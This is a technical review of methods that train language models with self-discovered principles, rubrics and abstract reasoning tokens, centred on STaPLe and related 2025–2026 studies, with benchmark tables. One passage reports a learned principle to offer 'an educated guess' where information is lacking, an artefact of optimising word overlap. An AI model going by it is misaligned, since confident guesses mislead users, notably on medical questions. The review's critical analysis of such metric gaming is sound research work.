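Every training example consists of a prompt and a reference response. The model drafts a response from the prompt alone, and a program measures how much the draft overlaps with the reference. The measure is Rouge-L, which looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is

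$$f = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference is "Please ring your vet today" and the draft is "You should call a vet today". They share "vet today", so the score is 4/11, or about 0.36. STaPLe sets aside drafts that score 0.4 or more as good enough. For the others, it goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the prompt, its draft and the reference, and proposes a high-level principle that would bring the draft closer to the reference. It does this 16 times.
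2. For each principle, the model criticises the draft on that quality alone. The reference is no longer in its input.
3. The model rewrites the draft under each principle and critique, again without the reference.
4. The program scores the 16 revisions and keeps the one closest to the reference, as long as it beats the draft. If none does, it discards the prompt.

With the draft, this takes 49 generations per prompt.

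In the example of the cat that has stopped eating, the model's draft says that cats sometimes skip meals and suggests wet food. It scores 0.21 (all scores here are made up). The reference tells the owner to ring a vet today and lists warning signs. Given the reference, the model proposes principles including "Empathy and Emotional Validation", "Conciseness and Clarity" and "Tell the owner to act quickly". The revision for empathy scores 0.26, the concise one 0.19 and the urgent one 0.33. If none of the other 13 revisions scores higher, STaPLe saves the owner's message, the draft, "Tell the owner to act quickly" and the urgent revision.

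The learning stage leaves out the critique and fine-tunes the model to write the saved principle and revision when given the prompt and draft. The model will have no reference at run time, so it has to learn which kinds of request and draft call for urgency. The next round starts from the newly trained model and uses new prompts.

Ramji and colleagues derive this loop from expectation-maximisation, with discovery as the expectation step, but the algorithm only loosely matches the derivation. In their equations, the chance of accepting a principle rises with the improvement it brings, whereas the algorithm takes the best of 16 and counts each saved example equally in training. More importantly, the exact posterior and BoLT's weights both give little weight to principles that the model could only have found by reading the reference, but STaPLe's acceptance rule depends only on the gain in similarity.

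A principle could simply repeat the reference. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely mainly on the prompt to prevent it. They ask for something high-level and give a format for naming it, which limits copying because a name of three or four words cannot contain much of a 200-word reply.

### From thousands of principles to a few dozen

Discovery yields thousands of different principles, many of them rewordings of each other. In the version of STaPLe that Ramji and colleagues call "constrained", a small network turns each principle into a vector, and a clustering algorithm merges nearby groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. In each cluster, the principle with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the representative and replaces the others throughout the training data. In the example, "Tell the owner to act quickly" might become "Urgency and Action Steps".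 The revision that the model wrote for the original wording stays the same.

The representatives form a constitution, which has 35 principles for IBM's Granite-3.1-8B, 29 for Llama-3.1-8B and 49 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each list is at most about half as long as the one from the first round. Llama's includes "Transparency and Honesty", "Avoiding Harm and Sensitivity" and "Precision Over Generality". Other principles are oddly narrow, such as Granite's "Recipe Variety" and "Emphasize the importance of understanding the pet's natural habitat and behavior". Qwen's list is repetitive, with "clarity" or "clarify" appearing in 22 of its 49 principles.

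Most examples fall under a few of these principles. For Llama and Granite, concise writing and empathy account for the largest shares. Ramji and colleagues attribute this to the summaries and harmlessness data among the prompts. In the last round, about 800 of Llama's 6,400 examples carry the label "Directness and Assertiveness."

Choosing one principle from a list of 29 conveys less than five bits, about as much as naming a letter of the alphabet, and less still if the model favours a few of them. Yet in the results below, models trained on the clustered principles did about as well as models trained on the originals. The exact wording of a principle therefore seems to matter little, and anything the principle contributes must come from a rough indication of which way to revise.

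Other ways of forming the list made little difference either. Labeling each cluster with its most frequent principle gave Llama an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.1% after four rounds, instead of 34.9%. Ramji and colleagues had inspected the clusters and manually set the distance at which merging stops. Choosing that distance automatically, to make clusters tight and well separated, changed the win rates of Llama and Granite by at most 0.3 points.

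### What the trained model writes

After training, the model writes a draft, the word "Principle" followed by the one it chose, and a refined response, all in a single output. Only the refined response counts in the evaluations. If the model names no principle, the judge sees the full output.

One prompt asked Llama for a blog post of under 300 words about a trip to Japan. Its draft was about 320 words long. The model then wrote the principle "Conciseness and Clarity" and a revision of about 160 words. The revision is an improvement because it meets the word limit, the user's one explicit rule, but it also introduces an error. The draft had correctly listed Kinkaku-ji among the temples of Kyoto, but the revision mentions it while describing Tokyo.

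Revising a good draft risks making it worse. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses principles supplied by people and does not train the model. The model rates its own draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises only if a rating falls below 3, partly to avoid this risk. STaPLe's training data contain only drafts that the model went on to improve, so they include no examples of leaving a good draft unchanged.

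In another example, a user asked Granite to rewrite a passage about the European Central Bank and include the words "ink" and "memoirs". The draft contained neither. The model chose the principle "Urgency and Action Steps", which has nothing to do with keywords, but the revision included both words in an invented sentence about the speaker's memoirs. The second attempt, rather than the principle, probably explains why the words appeared. Lee and colleagues found that models seldom fix problems that the feedback leaves out, so this may not happen often, but a fair control must also revise its draft.

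The principle is also a small part of what the model writes in these examples. In the Japan example, the model wrote about 480 words to produce a 160-word response, and the principle was three of the 480. STaPLe therefore uses no less computation at run time than the thinking models in the previous section.

### Results over four rounds

Ramji and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts equally from four public datasets. Two contain preferences between chat responses, one contains summaries of Reddit posts, and one contains questions about Wikipedia articles. For the preference data, the reference was the response annotators had chosen. The first round used 50,000 prompts and each later round used 10,000. In each round, between 48% and 71% of the prompts yielded a training example.

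They compared STaPLe with several alternatives. One was to prompt the original model to criticise and revise its response, as in *Self-Refine*, and another was to fine-tune it on the references from the first 50,000 prompts. The matched control, which they label "STaR", goes through the same discovery process but learns from the draft and revision without the principle. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates:

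| Model and training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no principle | 26.9 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama, principles | 26.9 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 33.4 |
| Llama, clustered principles | 26.9 | 31.9 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Granite, no principle | 30.2 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Granite, principles | 30.2 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 38.4 |
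| Granite, clustered principles | 30.2 | 36.2 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen, no principle | 30.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen, principles | 30.4 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, clustered principles | 30.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 39.9 |

The models trained with principles beat their controls in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.4 points, and so did the models trained with clustered principles. A win rate near 35% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a single gap of this size would be weak evidence. The result is more convincing because it holds across three models from different companies, although the rounds are not independent, since each builds on the one before.

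Prompting alone moved the win rates only slightly, to 26.1% for Llama, 31.7% for Granite and 30.7% for Qwen. Fine-tuning on the references did not help either, and Llama ended at 26.4%. So the references were useful for choosing among the model's own revisions, but not as text to imitate. This fits Phan and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning on human text largely teaches style. Fine-tuning may also have failed because the reference answers to the Wikipedia questions are usually only a few words long, which makes them poor training data for chat.

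For Llama and Granite, the scores with principles peaked in round 3 and then fell by 2.2 and 1.4 points respectively. With clustered principles, they fell by only 0.8 and 0.6 points. Ramji and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of principles has a stabilising effect, but differences this small could also be noise.

A judge also compared each round's responses with those from the round before. In round 4, Llama's new responses won 49.4% of comparisons and Granite's won 47.9%. With 541 prompts, neither figure is clearly different from 50%, so it is safer to conclude that these two models had stopped improving than that they were getting worse. Qwen's new responses still won 60.8%. A developer could use this test to decide how many rounds to run.

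In their abstract, Ramji and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points on AlpacaEval, which matches the round 3 results for all three models. After four rounds, Llama's gain was 6.5 points, or 8.0 with clustered principles.

Differences were smaller on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge. After four rounds, Llama averaged 7.71 out of 10 with principles and 7.56 without. Almost all of the difference was in the second turn, where Llama scored 7.30 with principles and 7.00 without. In the first turn, the scores were 8.13 and 8.11. Granite and Qwen showed the same pattern. In some second turns, the model has to rewrite its earlier answer, and practice in revising towards a named goal may help with that. The benchmark has only 80 questions. Ramji and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces the noise from sampling responses but cannot make up for having so few questions.

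### What the principle adds

Round 1 is the cleanest test because the same original model produced the data for both versions, so the training examples differed only in whether they included the principle. In later rounds, each version trained on examples from its own model from the previous round.

| Model | Gain from drafting and revising | Further gain from the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.2 | 3.1 |
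| Granite | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen | 4.1 | 2.8 |

These figures are points of AlpacaEval win rate in round 1. For two of the three models, a principle of a few words added more than all the other training did. By round 4, more of the gain came from revision. Qwen's control had gained 7.4 points, and the principle added another 2.4.

The comparison may understate the effect of principles, because the control learned from revisions that the model had written with a principle and a critique in context. The control's training data therefore already contained some of the benefit, and the extra 3 points or so come only from writing the principle out.

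Commitment could explain why writing out the principle helps, since a model that has just written "Conciseness and Clarity" is more likely to produce a short revision. The principle may also make revisions easier to learn by labeling them. One saved example may shorten a draft while the next makes a similar draft warmer and longer. With labels, the model can learn each kind of revision separately and then learn when to use it, rather than having to average over conflicting changes. STaPLe's results cannot separate these explanations.

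Ramji and colleagues did not test the trained models with a principle picked by a person or with an irrelevant one, though these additional controls could help.

They also did not test a free-form chain of thought, although they call the principle a latent reasoning trace and say that it serves a purpose "akin to" a chain of thought. Their control is confusingly named "STaR", since the original STaR teaches a model to write out its reasoning and this version leaves the reasoning out. Beating this control shows that a principle is better than no principle, but not that a principle can replace a chain of thought.

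The data for a more direct test already existed. During discovery, the model wrote a critique of up to 500 tokens for every principle, explaining what was wrong with the draft. Fine-tuning a third model on draft, critique and revision would have shown whether the full critique helps more than the short principle. The critique might help more, since specific feedback beat generic feedback on all three tasks in the experiments by Madaan and colleagues. But a small model's critiques are often wrong, and a wrong critique can do more damage than a vague principle.

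The gains in the previous section also do not show whether free-form thinking helps more than principles. Bhaskar and colleagues started from the same Llama model, and free-form thinking raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 7 to 13 points over a matched control, compared with 2 to 4 for STaPLe's principles. However, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model, and their control wrote a single response, whereas STaPLe's control writes a draft and a revision. The larger gain could come from the longer thoughts, the stronger training method or the weaker control.

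### The "IFEval" score

The paper's largest numbers come from IFEval, where Llama scored 68.9% with principles and 62.3% without after four rounds. These scores are win rates against the original model, with 50% meaning no change, rather than IFEval's usual pass rates. Ramji and colleagues used only IFEval's prompts and replaced its checking program with an open judge model, Prometheus-8x7B, which compares a response from the trained model with one from the original and picks the one that better reflects a principle.

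The judge compares both responses on the principle that STaPLe chose for that prompt. If STaPLe chose "Directness", the judge picks the more direct response, even if the user wanted something else. This gives STaPLe an advantage, because the control never chose a principle and only STaPLe's response was generated to follow the one being judged.

The score may have little to do with the instruction, as one example shows. The user wanted a cover letter to end with a particular line giving a phone number, and Llama's draft already did. The model chose the principle "Directness and Assertiveness" and tightened some phrases, for instance by removing "the opportunity to". The judge could fairly call the new letter more direct, but both versions follow the user's instruction equally well.

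The score does show that the models follow the principles when they revise. In a separate test, the judge compared each trained model's draft with its own revision and preferred the revision 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and round. It is not known whether the trained models follow checkable instructions better or worse than before. This would be worth testing, because several of the thinking models in the previous section got worse at it.

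### Word overlap and the need for references

Rouge-L is a crude measure of quality. The sentence "Please avoid your vet today" scores 0.8 against the reference "Please ring your vet today", although it gives the opposite advice. Short responses also tend to score higher when references are short. A correct 100-word answer that contains a three-word reference scores about 0.06, and shortening the answer almost anywhere raises its score. This may be another reason the models discovered conciseness so often.

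Ramji and colleagues answer this objection with a second set of runs, in which Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, rated each response from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference. The model revised any draft that scored below 9. After three rounds with clustered principles, the AlpacaEval win rates were close to the earlier ones:

| Model | Word overlap | Phi-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
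| Llama | 35.7 | 35.6 |
| Granite | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | 39.8 | 39.5 |

This is good evidence that the overall gains do not depend on word overlap. All 16 revisions come from the same model responding to the same prompt, so perhaps either method can pick out a useful one. But Ramji and colleagues did not retrain the control with Phi-4's choices, so they measured the gap between principle and no principle only with revisions chosen by word overlap.

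Both versions still need a reference for every prompt, and the principles they discover reflect whatever those references have in common. According to the paper, however, STaPLe works with any dataset that has trustworthy references or pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and users should filter out poor ones.

*Self-supervised alignment with mutual information* (2024) needs no reference responses or preference labels. It trains a model so that its responses depend more strongly on the constitution it is given, measured by how much knowing either the constitution or the response helps predict the other. On dialogue and summaries, the trained Mistral-7B won 66% to 77% of comparisons with the original pretrained model. But another model has to write the principles, and a response can follow a constitution closely without being good. STaPLe guards against that by keeping a principle only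 if following it moved some draft towards a reference response that people had approved.

*MAC* (2026) instead learns rules from mistakes. One agent labels personal information in documents according to a written constitution, and another reviews the errors and adds, edits or removes rules. Labelling has right answers, so an error can point to a faulty rule. STaPLe does not test whether a principle on its final list is good in general.

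Some of the discovered principles are doubtful. One in Llama's constitution is to offer "an educated guess if direct information is not available". It presumably arose because a guess overlaps more with a reference answer than an admission of ignorance does. A model that applied it to medical questions could do harm. Ramji and colleagues propose having people review the list after each discovery stage, before the model trains on it, and delete bad principles along with the examples they label. With 29 entries, this would take a reviewer a few minutes. They also warn that someone could run the same loop with harmful target responses and so train a model to make its answers worse.

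## Studies that place principles or rubrics in the prompt, the teacher or the judge

In STaPLe, the responding model writes a principle every time it answers, so the benefit could come from the principle's content or from the act of writing it. Other researchers have put the text in the prompt, or given it to a "teacher" copy of the model during training or to a judge. The text is often a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one request. For the owner of the cat that has stopped eating, "Tells her to ring a vet today" would be a criterion, while "Urgency" would be a principle.

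| Where the text goes | Who reads it | When | What remains at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The responding model | Whenever it responds | The text, as part of the input |
| Teacher's context | A copy of the model that guides training | In training only | Changed weights |
| Judge's context | A model that scores responses | While scoring | Changed weights, if the scores train a model |

### In the prompt

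In *SPRI* (Zhan, Azmat et al., 2025), a model writes principles for each request in a separate step. A critic model rates the principles from 1 to 5, and the first model revises them until they score at least 4, for up to four rounds. The principles then go into the prompt for the response, and the critic checks the response against them in the same way. Because the principles are part of the prompt, the researchers could replace them with other text and see what changed.

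Their hardest test used 30 Reddit posts by people in distress. The model had to help each writer see the situation differently, a technique that psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. GPT-4 scored how well the responses followed guidelines written by clinical psychologists, and how empathetic they were. These are averages over four models:

| Text in the prompt | Fit with the guidelines (of 10) | Empathy (of 5) |
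|---|---|---|
| No principle | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| No principle, repeated revision | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Principles written for the request | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| The psychologists' guidelines | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| One irrelevant principle | 4.4 | – |

The psychologists' guidelines had an advantage in the middle column, which measures agreement with those guidelines. The generated principles did better on empathy. However, the model that wrote them had seen one of the psychologists' guidelines as an example. Without that example, agreement with the guidelines fell to 7.7, barely above the score with no principle. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from the psychologists.

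The last row reports the irrelevant-principle test that STaPLe lacks. An irrelevant principle seriously hurt performance, though the amount varied by model. GPT-4o-mini dropped to 2.1 and Llama-3.1-70B only to 6.5. If principles helped just by giving the model more text to process, an irrelevant one should have helped too.

A prompt can also include principles that a model has learned once for a whole task. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called LEAP. It starts from a few solved examples, usually three. The model attempts each example 15 times, compares its wrong attempts with the correct solution, and writes a lesson from each. It can also condense the lessons into about five general principles. The prompt for every new question then includes either the lessons or the principles, along with the solved examples.

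LEAP raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.1% to 79.6% on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, but only from 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K. In both cases the model still wrote a chain of thought, so the principles supplemented it rather than replacing it. Gemini Pro did worse with LEAP on one question-answering benchmark, where its principles were too specific to the examples they came from.

Principles did not improve the GSM8K score of a weaker model, Llama-2-70B, even when GPT-4 wrote them. The model scored 52.5% without principles, between 47.0% and 50.6% with its own, and between 49.8% and 51.0% with GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues report that open models of the time wrote useful principles but did not follow them. The lessons also may not need to be written down. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) found that models did better on maths problems, on average, when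 the prompt showed wrong and right answers without explaining the mistakes.

A model that ignores principles can be trained to use them, which is the aim of SAMI, the method in *Self-supervised alignment with mutual information*. For each request x, the model writes responses under n different constitutions. Training then raises a lower bound on the mutual information between constitution C and response Y:

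$$I(Y; C \mid x) \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of a response under the constitution it was written for, and the denominator is its average probability under all n constitutions. With two constitutions, "be concise" and "be thorough", a response that is equally likely under both contributes log 1 = 0. A response written for "be concise" that is three times as likely under it as under "be thorough" contributes log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The maximum contribution is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A second version of the bound compares different responses under the same constitution, and SAMI averages the two versions.

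The source of the principles made little difference. On summaries, Mixtral-8x7B won 63% of comparisons with its original version after training on principles from the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 62% after training on principles from Claude Opus, a far stronger model. The skill also carried over to new principles, with Llama-3-70B winning 60% of comparisons on principles used in training and 63% on principles it had not seen. When the model first reasoned about how to apply the principles, these figures rose to 68% and 67%. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about three points, so the evidence that reasoning helped is suggestive but not strong. The judge also compared only how well the responses fitted the principles, not their overall quality.

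### In the teacher's context

Principles given to a teacher model can affect a student model whose training data omits them. Zhan and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct respond to thousands of requests with tailored principles in its prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on the responses alone. Across six models and two sets of requests, the fine-tuned models averaged 56.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. The average was 52.8% when the responses were written without principles and 53.9% when they were written with six generic principles. However, one Mistral chat model scored 66.1% before fine-tuning and at most 58.0% after it.

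Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, used a more direct method, in which the teacher corrects the student's own responses token by token. It has four steps:

1. The student writes a response $\hat{y}$ from the prompt alone.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the prompt, a rubric r and the student's response.
3. At each position in that response, both models compute probabilities for the next token.
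4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher never writes a response. In the main version, its weights slowly follow the student's, by 2% of the difference after each step. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_t \min\Big(5,\ \text{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, r, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ the response up to position t. The cap of 5 stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Suppose the student has written "She has not eaten since yesterday, so", and only two words can follow. The student gives "ring" a probability of 0.2 and "try" 0.8. The teacher, whose rubric mentions a vet, gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence at this position is 0.2 log(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.53. Where the rubric makes no difference, it is zero.

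In reinforcement learning with a rubric, by contrast, a judge checks the response against the criteria and gives the whole response one score. Bablani and colleagues compared the two methods on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics of about 11 criteria each. They also tried giving the teacher a reference response instead of the rubric.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
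|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.269 | 0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning with the rubric | 0.193 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| Teacher sees the reference | 0.172 | 0.274 | 0.134 |
| Teacher sees the rubric | 0.215 | 0.347 | 0.213 |
| Fine-tuning on responses written with the rubric | 0.169 | 0.226 | 0.176 |

The teacher rows show the best of four variants. The largest gain over reinforcement learning was 0.10, on Llama, where reinforcement learning had made the model worse. On Qwen2.5-7B the gain was only 0.01 to 0.02, with a standard error of up to 0.008 and one training run per method. However, the teacher method needed only one response per prompt, compared with eight for reinforcement learning, and used no judge during training.

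Bablani and colleagues argue that a rubric teaches better than a reference response because the reference is only one of many good responses. Before any training, they measured how much the rubric and the reference each changed the teacher's predictions. The rubric changed them 1.7 times as much as the reference did on responses written by the student, but the reference changed them more than five times as much as the rubric did on the reference response itself. A teacher that sees a reference can therefore continue that reference well, but it has less to offer a student that has started a different response.

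Another of their measurements supports only part of the argument. When the teacher was given the reference, it assigned the reference's own tokens a typical probability of 68%, compared with 21% for tokens in other good responses. When it was given the rubric instead, the figures were 10% and 20%. So the reference concentrated probability on its own tokens, but the rubric did not make the other good responses any more likely than the reference did.

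For the method to work, the student also had to write the training responses. When the teacher wrote them instead, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.154 with rubrics and 0.156 with references, both below the untrained model. Fine-tuning on responses written with the rubric in the prompt (the last row of the table) also did worse than the teacher method. The rubric's content was the same in all these cases, so how it reached the student mattered a great deal.

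In a second test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 science questions and measured what share of rubric criteria it met on ResearchQA, a set of research questions from many fields. The model scored 57.4% before training, 57.6% after reinforcement learning, 64.2% with the reference teacher and 66.6% with the rubric teacher. Here most of the gain came from having a teacher at all. Each reference was the best of six GPT-5.1 answers, so the references may have been more useful than those for HealthBench.

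Both benchmarks grade responses with rubrics, which favours a student trained on rubrics of a similar kind. Bablani and colleagues say that the advantage of rubrics over references may disappear if the rubric is poor or does not match what the final evaluation rewards. They also found that putting the teacher first in the KL divergence gave similar HealthBench scores but lowered the Qwen models' scores on IFEval, which is outside the training domain, by 3.4 to 4.6 points.

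The student reads no rubric and writes no principle at run time, unlike in deliberative alignment, where the trained model still reasons through safety rules before it answers. Extra tokens and commitment to a written principle therefore can't explain the student's gains. Related methods also remove the rubrics or principles by the end of training. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a model to write the teacher's rubrics. *RISED* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using criteria for good behaviour to guide the teacher and criteria for bad behaviour to guide which attempts the student makes. RuscaRL, a method described in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), uses rubrics to guide the model's attempts early in training and gradually withdraws them.

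### In the judge's context

A judge can produce its own intermediate variable by writing down what matters before it gives a score. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge at DeepSeek. It reads a request and one or more responses, writes principles suited to them, criticises each response and scores it from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward of +1 if it gives its highest score to the response marked as best in the dataset, and −1 otherwise.

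The trained judge, based on Google's Gemma-2-27B, averaged 69.9% on four judging benchmarks, compared with 67.5% without the step of writing principles. When it scored each case eight times, with new principles each time, and added up the scores, it averaged 70.6%, compared with 68.0% without principles. Scoring each case 32 times and using a second model to discard poor judgements raised the average to 72.8%.

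An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues tested whether the quality of principles matters, beyond simply having them. On the hard chat questions of one benchmark, GPT-4o judged 76.1% of cases correctly without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with only those principles that had led to correct verdicts. The untrained Gemma model scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same conditions. Self-written principles therefore helped GPT-4o only after filtering, but the filter used the correct verdicts, so the surviving principles may have hinted at the answers.

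*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it wrote from the request alone. Letting it see sample responses before writing the rubric raised its accuracy to 66.8%. The paper's full method reached 73.3%. It splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses satisfy, removes criteria that favour a weaker model's responses, and gives less weight to criteria that overlap. GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged with them in every case, so the 30-point range came from the rubrics' content.

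Human rubrics are still better than those written by models, and *RubricBench* (2026) reports that giving models more computation at run time does not close the gap. Judges do not always use the rubrics they are given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria and found that judges often failed to change their verdicts accordingly. The researchers could also partly predict scores from the rubric's wording without seeing any response.

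These experiments measure how well models judge responses, not how well they write them. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to respond and to write criteria for judging its responses. For each request, the model writes eight responses, reads them, and writes four sets of new criteria to add to a fixed basic rubric. A frozen copy of the original model rejects invalid criteria, and a larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the responses. The model earns rewards for responses that meet the criteria, and for criteria that are valid, distinguish between its responses, and rank them much as its other sets do. The system stores up to ten useful criteria per request for the next time that request appears.

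The researchers compared different writers of the criteria, using Qwen3-8B as the responding model. A Claude model not involved in training graded the final responses on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations.

| Who writes the criteria | When | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | – | 34.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | Once, before training | 38.9 |
| Experts | Once, before training | 41.8 |
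| Untrained Qwen3-8B | Throughout training | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Throughout training | 42.3 |
| The responding model, not rewarded for its criteria | Throughout training | 41.6 |
| The responding model, rewarded for its criteria | Throughout training | 45.1 |

EvoRubric averaged 56.3 across five medical, writing and science benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for a baseline that used criteria from a separate untrained model of the same size. With Qwen3-14B, the averages were 61.1 and 59.1. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's responses in 42% of cases and those of the 53.2 baseline in 28%, but the sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Removing the frozen checker raised the share of invalid stored criteria from 5% to 39% and lowered the score on a second medical benchmark below that of the untrained model.

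Learning to write criteria could help this model by producing better criteria or by improving the weights it also uses to respond. A judge preferred EvoRubric's criteria to the untrained model's in 72% of cases when both were written for the same fixed responses, which is evidence that the criteria improved. Testing the second possibility would require a separate generator trained with the same rewards, which the matched baselines do not include.

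A judge can also be given information that the responding model lacks. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, used a single Qwen2.5-7B model to write requests, responses and rubrics and to grade the responses. The model is given the source document behind the request when it writes rubrics, but not when it responds. DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses raised the chat version's Arena-Hard win rate from 50.1% to 53.8%. Fine-tuning it instead on reference responses written with access to the document lowered the win rate to 45.9%.

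### Content or the act of writing

*AMARIS* (2026) provides the most direct test of this question in a judge. The system keeps rewriting its rubrics during reinforcement learning, which might help because the rubrics get better or because they keep changing along with the model. To separate these explanations, the researchers restarted training with the final rubrics fixed from the beginning. Rewriting had added 1.9 points on HealthBench and 2.3 on WritingBench over the initial rubrics, and the fixed final rubrics kept all but 0.2 points of each gain. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the rubrics' content, although finding that content took a training run with rewriting.

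Results with prompts and teachers also suggest that guidance helps through its content. An irrelevant principle hurt reappraisals, and students of a teacher that read rubrics improved without writing anything extra. But these rubrics are long and specific. A HealthBench criterion can name the facts that a response should include, which a principle like "Conciseness and Clarity" does not do. The results are therefore better evidence that detailed guidance can be trained into a model's weights than that a five-word principle can.

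These studies also do not rule out that the act of writing helps, apart from the content written. SAMI's model followed principles somewhat better when it first wrote about how to apply them. DeepSeek's judge lost 2.4 points without its principles, but that comparison removes both the content and the writing. Researchers could run a cleaner test with STaPLe's trained models by letting one model choose its principle, then putting the same words in the prompt of a second copy trained to revise with a supplied principle. If both copies revised equally well, the writing would matter only as a way of choosing the principle.

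## Substitution experiments: invented tokens and hidden vectors in place of words

Every intermediate variable in the experiments so far was text that a person could read. Part of the benefit might come from the language itself, since a pretrained model has often seen advice like "be reassuring" followed by reassuring prose. Or the words might mostly give the model room for computation that it could do without them. To find out, researchers train one copy of a model to reason in sentences and another to use invented tokens or hidden vectors, then compare their responses.

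### How a model learns 64 new tokens

Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the method that Ramji and colleagues introduced in 2026, has the model write up to 128 tokens from an invented vocabulary of 64 before each response. Because the new tokens mean nothing at first, training begins with a warm-up on 600,000 examples, each with a prompt, a written chain of thought and a reference response. The warm-up repeats these steps three times:

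1. Put abstract tokens between the chain and the response. In the first round, a program picks them at random and tends to use more of them for longer chains. In later rounds, the model picks them after reading the prompt and the chain.
2. Train the model on the abstract tokens and the response, with an attention mask that controls which earlier positions each token can draw on. The abstract tokens can draw on the prompt and the chain. The response can draw on the prompt and the abstract tokens, but not on the chain.
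3. Discard the chain. The model picks abstract tokens from the prompt alone, then trains on those tokens followed by the reference response. This step is a form of self-distillation, because the model learns from tokens it chose itself.

Whenever the model generates abstract tokens, a program blocks all ordinary words and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the model gives token C a probability of 0.03, token F 0.01 and the other permitted tokens almost nothing, C rises to about 0.75 and F to about 0.25.

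Reinforcement learning follows and uses no written chains. A judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scores the responses from 0 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The update compares scores within a group of outputs, as described earlier, and changes both how the model picks tokens and how it writes responses.

The mask in step 2 is what gives the tokens a job. Suppose the chain for the cat's owner notes that hiding often means pain, and the reference response asks about pain. The response cannot draw on the chain, so the remark can only help if the network has stored something about it at the positions of the abstract tokens. Ramji and colleagues express this as an inequality:

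$$I(C; Y \mid X, Z) \ \leq\ I(C; H_Z \mid X, Z)$$

X is the prompt, C the written chain, Z the abstract tokens, $H_Z$ the hidden states at their positions, Y the response, and I mutual information. The response can reflect no more of the chain than those hidden states do, because it depends on the chain only through them.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and it would still hold if the model ignored the abstract tokens. It also applies only to step 2. At run time there is no chain, so the hidden states depend only on the prompt, the weights and the tokens the model has sampled. Step 3 and reinforcement learning have to train the model to choose useful tokens under those conditions.

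### Abstract tokens against written chains

The Qwen3-8B comparison includes several other ways to shorten or remove reasoning. Qwen's built-in thinking mode was off throughout. Each cell gives the score, then the average number of tokens per prompt, counting the response and whatever came before it.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 (1,205) | 52.4 (322) | 51.1 (527) |
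| Fine-tuning without chains | 85.8 (394) | 54.9 (298) | 51.3 (331) |
| Fine-tuning with written chains | 89.8 (1,522) | 57.0 (460) | 54.8 (679) |
| Written chains, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.4 (496) | 58.1 (735) |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 (142) | 46.7 (212) | 49.0 (173) |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6 (169) | 55.3 (245) | 52.7 (136) |
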